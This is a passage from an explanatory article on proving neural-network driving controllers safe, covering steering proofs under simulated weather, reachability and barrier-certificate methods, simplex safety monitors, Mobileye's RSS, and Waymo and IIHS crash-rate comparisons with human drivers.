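They worked in the CARLA simulator on two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. A separate controller held a simulated Tesla Model 3 at 20 mph (8.94 m/s), so the network only steered. For each road, the team trained one network on clear conditions and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial networks needed larger input images to stay in their lane and had 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs. All four learned from larger "teacher" networks similar to PilotNet. The team did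 not verify the teacher networks.

A proof about fog needs a mathematical description of foggy pictures. Allowing every pixel to change independently would not work, because a range wide enough to include a night scene also includes pictures that no camera could take. Ghalan's team instead rendered each scene twice from the same camera position, once clear and once with the disturbance, and blended the two:

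x(s) = x_clear + s(x_disturbed − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

The picture is clear at s = 0, and the disturbance has its full strength at s = 1. The verifier must cover one unknown number per position instead of thousands of pixels.

The team had first tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced CARLA's foggy pictures fairly well, with an R² of 0.848, but affected the networks far more strongly than the rendered fog did. Two pictures that look similar to a person can therefore have different effects on a steering network. The team left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element, which a blend of two fixed pictures cannot represent.

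### How much steering error the lane allows

The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres including its mirrors, so a centred car has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to spare on each side. Ghalan and colleagues calculated the steering error that would use up this margin.

Suppose that the steering angle is wrong by a constant Δδ, in radians. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L then turns away from its proper direction at a rate of about vΔδ/L. After t seconds, its heading is off by vΔδt/L, and it drifts sideways at v times that angle. Adding up the drift over T seconds gives

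sideways drift = v²T²Δδ/(2L).

With L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, a drift of 0.668 metres corresponds to

Δδ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668)/(8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees.

The networks express steering as a share of the maximum angle of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

The team assumed that a steering error lasts 1.85 seconds, the calculation's horizon, before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. They chose this value by looking at when cars on the highway began to leave their lane, and used it unchanged on the arterial road.

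For each position along the road, the verifier bounded the difference between the network's steering on the blended picture and its steering on the clear one. The team averaged these differences over the lap and called the result the steering bias. A network passed if the bias stayed within ±0.0120 for every choice of strengths, even if the strength changed from one position to the next. To tighten the bounds, the team divided the strength range at each position into 16 pieces. With only four pieces, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the tolerance.

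### Results on the two roads

The team also drove three laps for every case with the disturbance at full strength. The table leaves out the clear condition, where the bias is zero by definition.

| Road | Trained on | Condition | Farthest from lane centre | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | fog | 0.40 m | passed |
| Highway | clear only | night | left its lane | refused |
| Highway | clear only | low sun | left its lane | refused |
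| Highway | all four | fog | 0.11 m | passed |
| Highway | all four | night | 0.26 m | passed |
| Highway | all four | low sun | 0.16 m | passed |
| Arterial | clear only | fog | left its lane | refused |
| Arterial | clear only | night | left its lane | refused |
| Arterial | clear only | low sun | left its lane | refused |
| Arterial | all four | fog | 0.59 m | refused |
| Arterial | all four | night | 0.30 m | refused |
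| Arterial | all four | low sun | 0.67 m | passed |

On the highway, the proofs and the laps agreed in all six cases, partly because the team had chosen its method and fitted the horizon on that road. The arterial road is the fairer test, and the proofs and laps agreed there in four of six cases.

The most important result is that a check at full-strength fog alone would have passed the arterial network trained only on clear pictures, even though the car left its lane on every lap. The network's bias at full strength was 0.69 times the tolerance. When the team checked the whole blend, the bias reached 1.01 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.41, so the network failed the check. Low sun showed the same problem more clearly, with a bias of 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60.

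A disturbance can affect the steering most at medium strength because, as s rises, the output of a ReLU network follows a chain of straight segments that can go up and then down again. For example, doubling one weight in the small network from the start of this section gives y = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 2 but 1 at x = 1. Testing only x = 0 and x = 2 would miss this change.

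The two arterial networks that failed the proof although they drove cleanly are the same network under two conditions, fog and night. Its bias stayed within the tolerance when the strength of the condition was constant, but reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night when the strength varied from position to position in the most harmful way. Ghalan's team found specific sequences of strengths that pushed the bias past the tolerance, so the failures did not come from loose bounds. Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to thicken and thin every 14 metres in the pattern needed to produce such a large bias, and CARLA's fog is uniform along the road.

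### What the steering proofs establish

To find the worst combination of ten possible strengths at each of the arterial road's 133 positions, a tester would only have to run the network on 1,330 pictures. The bias is an average over the positions, so its largest value is the average of the largest values at each one. The tester therefore doesn't need to drive all 10¹³³ combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues point out would be far too many. The proof's advantage over this test is that it also covers every strength between the ten.

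A more serious problem is that a pass proves a limit on the average steering error, but doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane. The positions are about 14 metres apart, so the car takes 1.6 seconds to get from one to the next, and an error that lasts for two positions can be long enough to take it out of its lane. Suppose the steering is wrong by ten times the tolerance at three successive positions and perfect at the other 130. Without a correction, the car would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds, but the average bias would be only 30/133, or about 0.23, of the tolerance. The team had tried judging each network by its worst single picture, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly.

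This may also be why the arterial network left its lane in full-strength fog with a bias of only 0.69. Or the car may have drifted away from the positions where the team had taken the pictures, so that its camera showed views the proof did not cover. The higher bias at a strength of 0.41 cannot be the reason, since no laps were driven at that strength. The whole-range check gave the right result for this network, but these laps do not confirm that medium fog makes it fail.

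The fog result is also very sensitive to the fitted horizon T. The tolerance is proportional to 1/T², so shortening T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would lower the ratio from 1.01 to the limit of 1. With T at 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time to a surprise, the worst single strength of fog would give only 0.66 times the tolerance. Low sun would still exceed the tolerance, at 1.23 times.

Passing the proof was also a poor guide to how much room the car had left. In low sun, the network trained on all four conditions passed, but its car used almost all of the 0.67-metre margin. The same network failed the proof at night, though its car never strayed more than 0.30 metres. The bias measures only what the disturbance adds to the network's steering on clear pictures, and this network's car already strayed 0.40 metres on a clear day.

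Blended pictures also differ from real weather. In real fog, distant objects fade first, so a thin fog hides a far-off car but not the road just ahead. A blend at a strength of 0.41 instead keeps 59% of the clear picture at every distance. Similarly, mixing a sunny picture with a shaded one doesn't move the shadows to where a lower sun would cast them.

The proofs cover steering at 20 mph on two simulated roads, with no braking and no other traffic. Under the same formula, the steering error allowed at 40 mph would be a quarter of that allowed at 20 mph.

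### The size of current driving models

The largest network in the steering study has 101,888 ReLUs, about as many as its PilotNet-like teacher, which had roughly 107,000. That makes it similar in size to a design from 2016. Alpamayo 2 Super has about 136,000 times as many weights as the original PilotNet, and even the compressed version that NVIDIA plans for cars would have about 8,000 times as many.

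The VGG16 results show that verifiers can handle a network with 138 million weights if the set of inputs is small enough. But current driving models are deeper and mostly transformers. Ghalan and colleagues found that a deeper network had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as a shallower one with the same number of units. On the competition's vision transformers, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 cases undecided, even though these networks had fewer than 80,000 weights. As far as these studies indicate, nobody has yet published a comparable proof for a full-size driving model.

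### Describing pictures to a verifier

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its five inputs have a physical meaning. "The other aircraft is close and straight ahead" translates directly into limits on a distance and an angle. A statement about what a camera image shows can't be translated into limits on pixel values in the same way.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that calculated the next point a car should drive towards. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering left when the road bends sharply right, but they could not express "the road bends sharply right" as conditions on pixels. When they allowed all possible pixel values, the verifier produced counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic, such as pictures without any texture.

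They solved this by training a second, small network to recognise right-hand bends from the values in one of the Audi network's last layers. The verifier then had to examine only the layers after that one, checking whether any values in it could make the small network detect a right-hand bend while the Audi network steered left. To exclude unrealistic values, the team allowed only those within the ranges seen in recordings from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. If a unit's values had always been between −0.1 and 0.6, for example, the proof assumed that they would stay there, so the car would have to check this while driving.

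Under these assumptions, Cheng's team proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, which would also take the car off the road, and they suspected that the network itself was at fault. The proof also depends on the small network's accuracy, since it does not cover right-hand bends that the small network fails to recognise.

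The method failed for vehicles in neighbouring lanes. The small network detected them little better than chance, probably because the Audi network had discarded that information before its last layers. The method can only express properties in terms of what a steering network still represents in its last layers, so it can't prove anything about a pedestrian the network does not represent there, which is the case where a proof would be most valuable.

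Another approach, used in the 2026 competition, relies on image generators that each turn five numbers into a small picture of a car ahead. One number sets the distance to the car and the other four vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate matches the distance that was set. This property has a clear physical meaning, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cases. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which are at most 64 pixels wide and may not include a car with an open boot or a mattress on its roof.

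A proof covers only the inputs that someone has specified, and nobody can specify the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Pedestrians can carry umbrellas, push bicycles or stand half hidden behind a van, and any conditions broad enough to include all of them would also include images with no pedestrian. Engineers can avoid this problem by proving properties of a planner that, like PlanT 2.0, receives a list of objects. They could then specify exactly how far from an obstacle the car must start to brake at each speed. Such a proof would assume that the list is correct, so it would not guarantee that the car brakes for a pedestrian missing from the list.

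## Proofs about the moving car and safety monitors

A proof that a whole drive is safe has to include the car's motion, because a proof about a network's output covers only one decision. A car makes ten or more decisions a second, and each one changes the network's next input. A planner that always starts braking at the right distance can still hit an obstacle if it releases the brake a second later. Small errors also add up. If a proof guarantees that a network never brakes more than 1 m/s² too weakly, an error of that size lasting four seconds still leaves the car ½ × 1 × 4² = 8 metres too far forward and 4 m/s too fast.

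### Following a set of states through time

Reachability analysis calculates a car's reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in after a given time. Take a car that approaches a stopped obstacle and adjusts its braking every 0.05 seconds. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the deceleration, then

d(next) = d − 0.05v

v(next) = v − 0.05a.

The analysis repeats four steps:

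1. Start with a set of states, such as all distances from 40 to 40.6 metres combined with all speeds from 15 to 15.3 m/s.
2. Use bound propagation to limit the network's output for the whole set. Suppose the result is a deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s².
3. Put the extreme values into the vehicle equations. The new distance lies between 39.24 and 39.85 metres, and the new speed between 14.7 and 15.1 m/s.
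4. Use this new box of states as the starting set for the next step.

If no box contains a distance of zero before the car has stopped, no car from the starting set hits the obstacle.

The boxes are usually larger than the true reachable sets. Suppose the network brakes at 4 m/s² when the speed is 15 m/s and at 6 m/s² when it is 15.3 m/s, with braking increasing linearly in between. The slowest car then slows to 14.8 m/s and the fastest to 15.0 m/s, so the true range of speeds narrows from 0.3 to 0.2 m/s. The calculated range widens to 0.4 m/s, because the box allows for the slowest car braking at 6 m/s² and the fastest at 4 m/s², which the network would never do. Even if the limits on braking stayed 2 m/s² apart, the box would span 4.3 m/s in speed and 5.1 metres in position after two seconds. It can grow faster than this, because a wider box also loosens the limits on the network's output.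 Eventually the box may include a collision that no real car could have, and the proof fails.

### What current tools can prove

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program that reduces this over-estimation. CLIPPER joins the network and the vehicle equations for all time steps into one calculation, so bound propagation can account for how speed, distance and braking depend on each other. Where the limits are still too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound, which divides the range of states into pieces and computes limits for each piece. It can divide the states at any time step. In two tests with the same number of pieces, the final sets were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than when CLIPPER divided only the starting states.

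The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from an annual competition. The property was false in four of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six of the other eight. The table shows some of these eight problems.

| System | Numbers in the state | Hidden units in the network | Time steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | proved in 0.5 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 | proved in 3.5 s |
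| Simplified car driving to a goal | 4 | 500 | 50 | proved in 79 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 30 | proved in 865 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | undecided |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | undecided |

In the cruise control problem, a car at about 30 m/s follows a faster one that suddenly brakes. The proof shows that for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds. CLIPPER solved every problem that any of the five older tools in the comparison solved. For a second robot network, trained to resist harmful changes to its input, the proof took 106 seconds instead of 865, so training can make a network easier to verify.

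These networks receive a few exact numbers, but Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to an emergency braking system that receives artificial images of a stopped obstacle. An earlier study by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each the size of the starting box in the example above. That study could analyze at most three consecutive decisions, or 0.15 seconds of driving, in one calculation, and it neither proved nor disproved safety for 3,868 cells. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them and left 2,752 open. Some of the settled cells required no analysis of the network because drag alone would have stopped the car in time.

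### A region the car never leaves

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) points out that reachability tools cannot give guarantees over unlimited time, because their approximation errors build up. The alternative is to find a region of safe states and prove that the car can never leave it. The proof only has to show that a single step from any state in the region ends inside the region, since the same argument then applies to every later step.

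A barrier certificate is a function that defines such a region. It is negative for every state in which the car has crashed, and a proof shows that it can never fall from a positive value to a negative one. For a car that can brake at b and is approaching a stopped obstacle, one suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the obstacle, with b = 7 m/s², h is 31.4 metres. While the car brakes at b, the distance d and the braking distance v²/(2b) shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. The car is safe as long as it starts braking before h reaches zero.

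Finding a suitable function is much harder for more complicated vehicles. One option is to train a certificate together with the controller. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) did this in under ten minutes for a quadrotor with ten numbers in its state. The certificate guarantees that nearby flight paths converge within a given region, but not that the quadrotor avoids obstacles. The paper also showed that how a formula is written can determine whether a proof succeeds. In one example, a quantity had to be zero or less. Interval arithmetic gave a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for one form of the formula and −5 to 0 for an equivalent form with fewer repeated variables.

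### The highway car in KeYmaera X

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the idea of a safe region to a car on a highway. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine a program with continuous motion. When the controlled car is behind another one, its safe region contains the states in which

x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B).

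Here x and v are the position and speed of the controlled car, x′ and v′ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. The controlled car can always brake at b or harder, and the car ahead never brakes harder than B. The condition means that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching.

The researchers then defined a control envelope, the set of commands that are safe in each state. The controller may choose any acceleration as long as the car can still stop in time if it starts braking at its next decision. If its choice fails this test, the car must brake. Prebet and colleagues proved that a car within this envelope never hits the car ahead, however long the trip lasts. The proof keeps b, B and the other constants as symbols, so it holds for any permitted values.

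The proof also assumes that the controller reacts within a fixed maximum time and that the brakes deliver at least b, though reaction time and braking strength can vary within those limits. The road is a single straight lane, neither car reverses, and the car starts in a state from which it can still avoid a crash. The controller receives exact positions and speeds, so the proof does not cover sensing errors.

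### What the proof revealed about the network

The guarantee applies to a neural network only if the network's choice lies within the envelope for every state in the safe region. Prebet and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning in a simple highway simulator, where it could brake, hold its speed or accelerate. They then ran a verifier, which after 3.6 hours had found 14,917 regions of states where the network's choice was unsafe. Simulated drives based on these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

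The researchers attribute the failures largely to the simulator. Cars ahead rarely braked hard in training, and the controlled car's brakes always worked at full strength. The network could therefore earn high rewards without learning how much distance the car needs for an emergency stop with weaker brakes.

The researchers trained a second, smaller network with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test drives without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of unsafe choices, which led to 4,852 simulated crashes in ordinary traffic. In 181 of these cases, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which contradicted the proof. This happened because the simulator calculated motion in coarse time steps. With finer steps, the car no longer crashed when it braked fully, but in almost all of these cases it still crashed when it followed the network's choice. CLIPPER's proofs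 also describe motion in fixed time steps, so they do not automatically hold for the continuous motion of a real car.

*Vancomycert* applied the same approach successfully to a network that chooses antibiotic doses. The network has to keep the drug's concentration in the blood below a toxic level, and whether a dose is safe depends only on the current concentration. Sirman and colleagues proved that if each dose stays within this limit, the concentration remains safe over any number of doses. Their proof uses a simplified model of the body, and a rule for traffic has to account for many more measurements.

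### The simplex design

Although Prebet and colleagues could not prove their network safe, they could use the envelope as a safety monitor, a simpler component that checks or overrides the network's commands as the car drives. In 1,000 simulated drives, the car ahead made an emergency stop and the controlled car's brakes worked only at their guaranteed minimum. The first network crashed in 99.6% of these drives without a monitor. Two versions of the monitor each prevented every crash, one by replacing unsafe commands with braking and the other by choosing the network's next preference among the safe commands.

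Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, discuss the general form of this arrangement, the simplex method. One controller drives under normal conditions, and the system switches to a safe fallback controller when a monitor detects a problem. It must switch while the fallback can still prevent a crash. Engineers need to prove only that the monitor and the fallback work, whatever the network does.

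### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The Israeli company Mobileye developed a set of formal safety rules called responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate the minimum distance to the car ahead as

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v′²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. As before, v and v′ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b is the rear car's guaranteed braking and B the front car's hardest braking. The response time is ρ, and a is the rear car's strongest acceleration during that time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

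Suppose that both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 metres,

or about 1.8 seconds' travel. The calculation is the same as in the KeYmaera X study, except that RSS assumes the strongest possible acceleration during the response time instead of the one the controller chose.

Under these assumptions, a rear car cannot hit the car ahead if it keeps this distance and brakes at b or harder within the response time whenever the gap becomes too short. The gap must become too short before any collision, and the formula ensures that the remaining distance is enough to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a proof by induction. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the rules for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other in the same lane,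 where both drivers share responsibility for braking.

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. If it had braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car in the example would have needed a gap of 66.4 metres. Assuming an unlimited B would remove this risk, but the rear car would then have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary and stay 111 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine how much traffic flow to give up for safety. RSS guarantees only that a car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from driving into it.

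### Cars with a learned and a conventional system

The Mercedes-Benz CLA's driver-assistance system combines both approaches. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the software, an end-to-end model does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that this redundancy extends to sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's full system also includes a "policy and safety evaluator", according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

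The CLA had the highest overall score of the 49 models that the European testing organisation Euro NCAP assessed in 2025. The score also covers crash protection, and the tests assess the whole car, so the result doesn't show how often the conventional system corrects the learned one.

Waymo describes its checking layer as an AI-based system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo also says that the model that generates the paths produces signals for validating them. A learned checker may recognise dangers that a fixed set of formulas would miss, but it needs its own evidence that it works. If it shares information with the driving model, an error in that information can affect both the driving and the check.

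### Errors shared by the network and its monitor

A monitor can apply a correct formula to incorrect measurements. In the example above, suppose the car ahead is driving at 25 m/s but the sensors report 30 m/s. The safe distance is then 72.3 metres, but the monitor accepts 55.1 metres. If the perception system misses the car, the monitor has no distance to check.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) includes measurement errors in the proof. The method assumes that each estimate can be wrong by up to a set amount, then calculates all the states from which the worst sequence of errors could lead to a failure. Lin, Pinto and Bansal demonstrated it on a taxiing aircraft and a rover. Barrier functions can also allow for such errors, but a suitable function may not exist if the errors are too large.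 Both approaches are better suited to a distance that is wrong by a metre or two than to a vehicle missing from the list of detected objects.

Mobileye uses independent sensors. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two completely separate self-driving systems. According to the company's safety methodology, one perception system uses only cameras and the other uses radar and laser scanners, so the probability that both miss an object is the product of their separate probabilities. If each misses one object in 10,000, both would miss only one in 100 million.

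This calculation requires the errors to be independent. If 1% of the first system's misses have a cause that also defeats the second, such as heavy snow, both will miss at least one object in a million, about 100 times as many as if their errors were independent. Using different sensors reduces the number of shared causes. For example, radar can work through fog that blinds a camera. But a laser scanner helps only if the software uses its data correctly. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ failed to mark an obstacle that its laser points clearly outlined. A monitor that checks the laser points directly could avoid that failure, but it might also brake for harmless objects.

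### Needless braking and unsafe stops

Adding sensors can also cause more false alarms. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that a car with three kinds of sensor would brake unnecessarily about three times as often if any one of them could trigger the brakes. Requiring two of the three to agree would make false alarms much rarer, but the car would ignore a real obstacle that only one sensor had detected. Voting also works poorly for choices such as which way to steer, because three systems can propose three different paths. Mobileye's design instead has a primary system, a fallback and a "guardian" that chooses between them, so the car fails only if at least two parts fail.

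Even with perfect sensors, a monitor can be too cautious. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on an electric bike could suddenly ride out. A car that could stop in time in every such case would have to drive so slowly that it blocked traffic. The formula cannot determine how much risk is reasonable, so people have to decide this before anyone can prove that a car stays within that limit.

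Braking may also be the wrong response. In the KeYmaera X study, the fallback for a car with another car behind it was to accelerate. Prebet and colleagues proved the cases with a car ahead and a car behind separately, but on a real road both can occur at once and require opposite actions. RSS avoids this conflict by making the rear driver responsible for the gap, so the car in front never has to speed up to escape. It can still be hit if the driver behind doesn't follow the rule.

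A car that stops after a fault may stop in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing. Steiner therefore argues in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* that self-driving cars must be "fail-operational", meaning that they keep working after a failure. Fremont and colleagues describe fallbacks that bring the car to a safer place or hand control to a person, and note that a fallback may need to break a minor rule, for example by parking where parking is forbidden. To reach the side of the road, the car needs sensors, steering and a computer that still work after the fault.

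## Road mileage and crash investigations

Proofs and safety monitors depend on assumptions about how sensors, brakes and other drivers behave, but a car that has driven millions of miles on public roads has dealt with their actual behavior. Crash rates measure how often the whole system fails, and investigations of individual crashes sometimes reveal why.

### The rule of three

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently of each other, at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability that a fleet drives n miles without one is then e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

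e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, its death rate is, with 95% confidence, at most three per 100 million miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

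Even a system with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of driving 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n, so the fleet must drive 435 million miles to support the same claim.

Milder crashes allow a comparison with human drivers much sooner because such crashes are more common. The table applies the rule of three to the human crash rates that Waymo uses as benchmarks in the cities where it operates. The first row instead uses the 2013 national death rate.

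| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Using minor crashes to estimate the risk of death also assumes that a system with few minor crashes has few fatal ones. This is plausible for dangers that cause both kinds, such as running red lights. It is less plausible for rare errors at full speed, because a car could handle everyday traffic better than any person and still drive into a type of obstacle that it meets once in 50 million miles.

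### When the software changes

The rule of three also assumes λ stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. A retrained network can match the old one's test score and still behave differently in unusual situations, as the experiments with random seeds showed. Miles driven by the old version are evidence of the new version's safety only if there is some other reason to believe the update did not make the system less safe.

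Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It responds to criticism of this practice by saying that recent versions account for most of the miles, that researchers have long pooled data this way when studying features such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. Waymo approves each new version through a separate process before release.

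Waymo's fleet is now large enough to provide some evidence about a single version. Its cars had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June, so they were driving nearly 4 million miles a week. A version that ran in every car for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a record with none would be some evidence that the version is safe. But they would cause only about 0.26 deaths, so the absence of deaths would provide almost no evidence.

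### Waymo's crash record

The 271.3 million miles were driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares its crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
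|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rates as exact. The first row includes only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes could easily occur by chance if the true average were six, but not if it were 58.

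These figures include every crash in which another vehicle or person touched the Waymo car, whoever was at fault. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, of which they had 88, compared with an expected 169.

In September 2026, Waymo estimated from the overall result that at least 841 people had been spared an injury. The estimate assumes one injured person per crash and that average human drivers would otherwise have driven the same miles.

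### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, examined driverless and supervised test cars from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The main difficulty was that companies had to report any physical contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, while people often don't report even serious damage to the police.

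The researchers therefore read the reports on 977 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They excluded about a quarter because, for example, a person had been driving or the car had only scraped a parking ramp. They judged that 159 of the remaining 736 would or might have been reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

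Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), a reduction of 68%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The width of such an interval depends almost entirely on the number of Waymo crashes, k. A good approximation is

ratio × e^(±1.96/√k).

With 64 crashes, the confidence limits lie a factor of 1.28 above and below the ratio. The 900,509 human crashes in the study add practically no uncertainty. With three crashes, the factor is 3.1, which is why Teoh and colleagues could say little about collisions with cyclists. Waymo's rate for these was 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger and more recent dataset has 9 cyclist crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 65. In Austin, Waymo's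 overall crash rate was slightly above the human rate, but it is based on only two crashes. San Francisco is a more meaningful exception to the general pattern, since Waymo's rate there was only 35% lower than the human rate.

The study found no fatal Waymo crashes. By the rule of three, having no fatal crashes in 50 million miles gives an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million, so the limit is nearly three times the human rate. Average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of driving the same 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result.

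In the IIHS results for collisions between two vehicles, driverless Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, while human drivers would have done so about 22 times over the same distance. Waymo's system as a whole clearly accounts for how braking distance depends on speed, at least on city streets. The crash rate cannot show whether a network learned this relationship, because a separate layer in Waymo's software also checks each path against physical limits.

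Crash data from real roads are the strongest evidence that a system containing unproved neural networks can drive more safely than people within a limited domain. The safety advantage is large, and two groups using different methods agree on it. However, the IIHS analysis still depends on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

### Objections to the comparison

Some critics question the human crash rates. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

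Empty cars may also bias the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 25 of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone on board. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and its rate of crashes in which an airbag inflates is also 82% lower. Empty cars therefore cannot explain much of the difference.

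The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a system safe. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, that used drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as a stricter comparison. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers. Their cars have better safety equipment than older ones, but the group can still include drunk drivers.

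According to Quartz, analysts also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The data include no appreciable snow and no freeways, and they account for differences between districts but not between day and night. This criticism limits where the results apply but does not undermine them there. Nearly half of the 64 crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, and none on roads with a limit above 45 mph. The low rate of rear-end crashes therefore does not show how the cars would perform at freeway speeds, where braking distances are several times as long.

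Waymo's staff can also advise a car remotely when it encounters something confusing. The company says an independent audit found its cars to be autonomous by the industry's standards. Even so, the crash rates are for a service that combines networks, written rules, maps and people, and they would not necessarily be the same for the networks alone.

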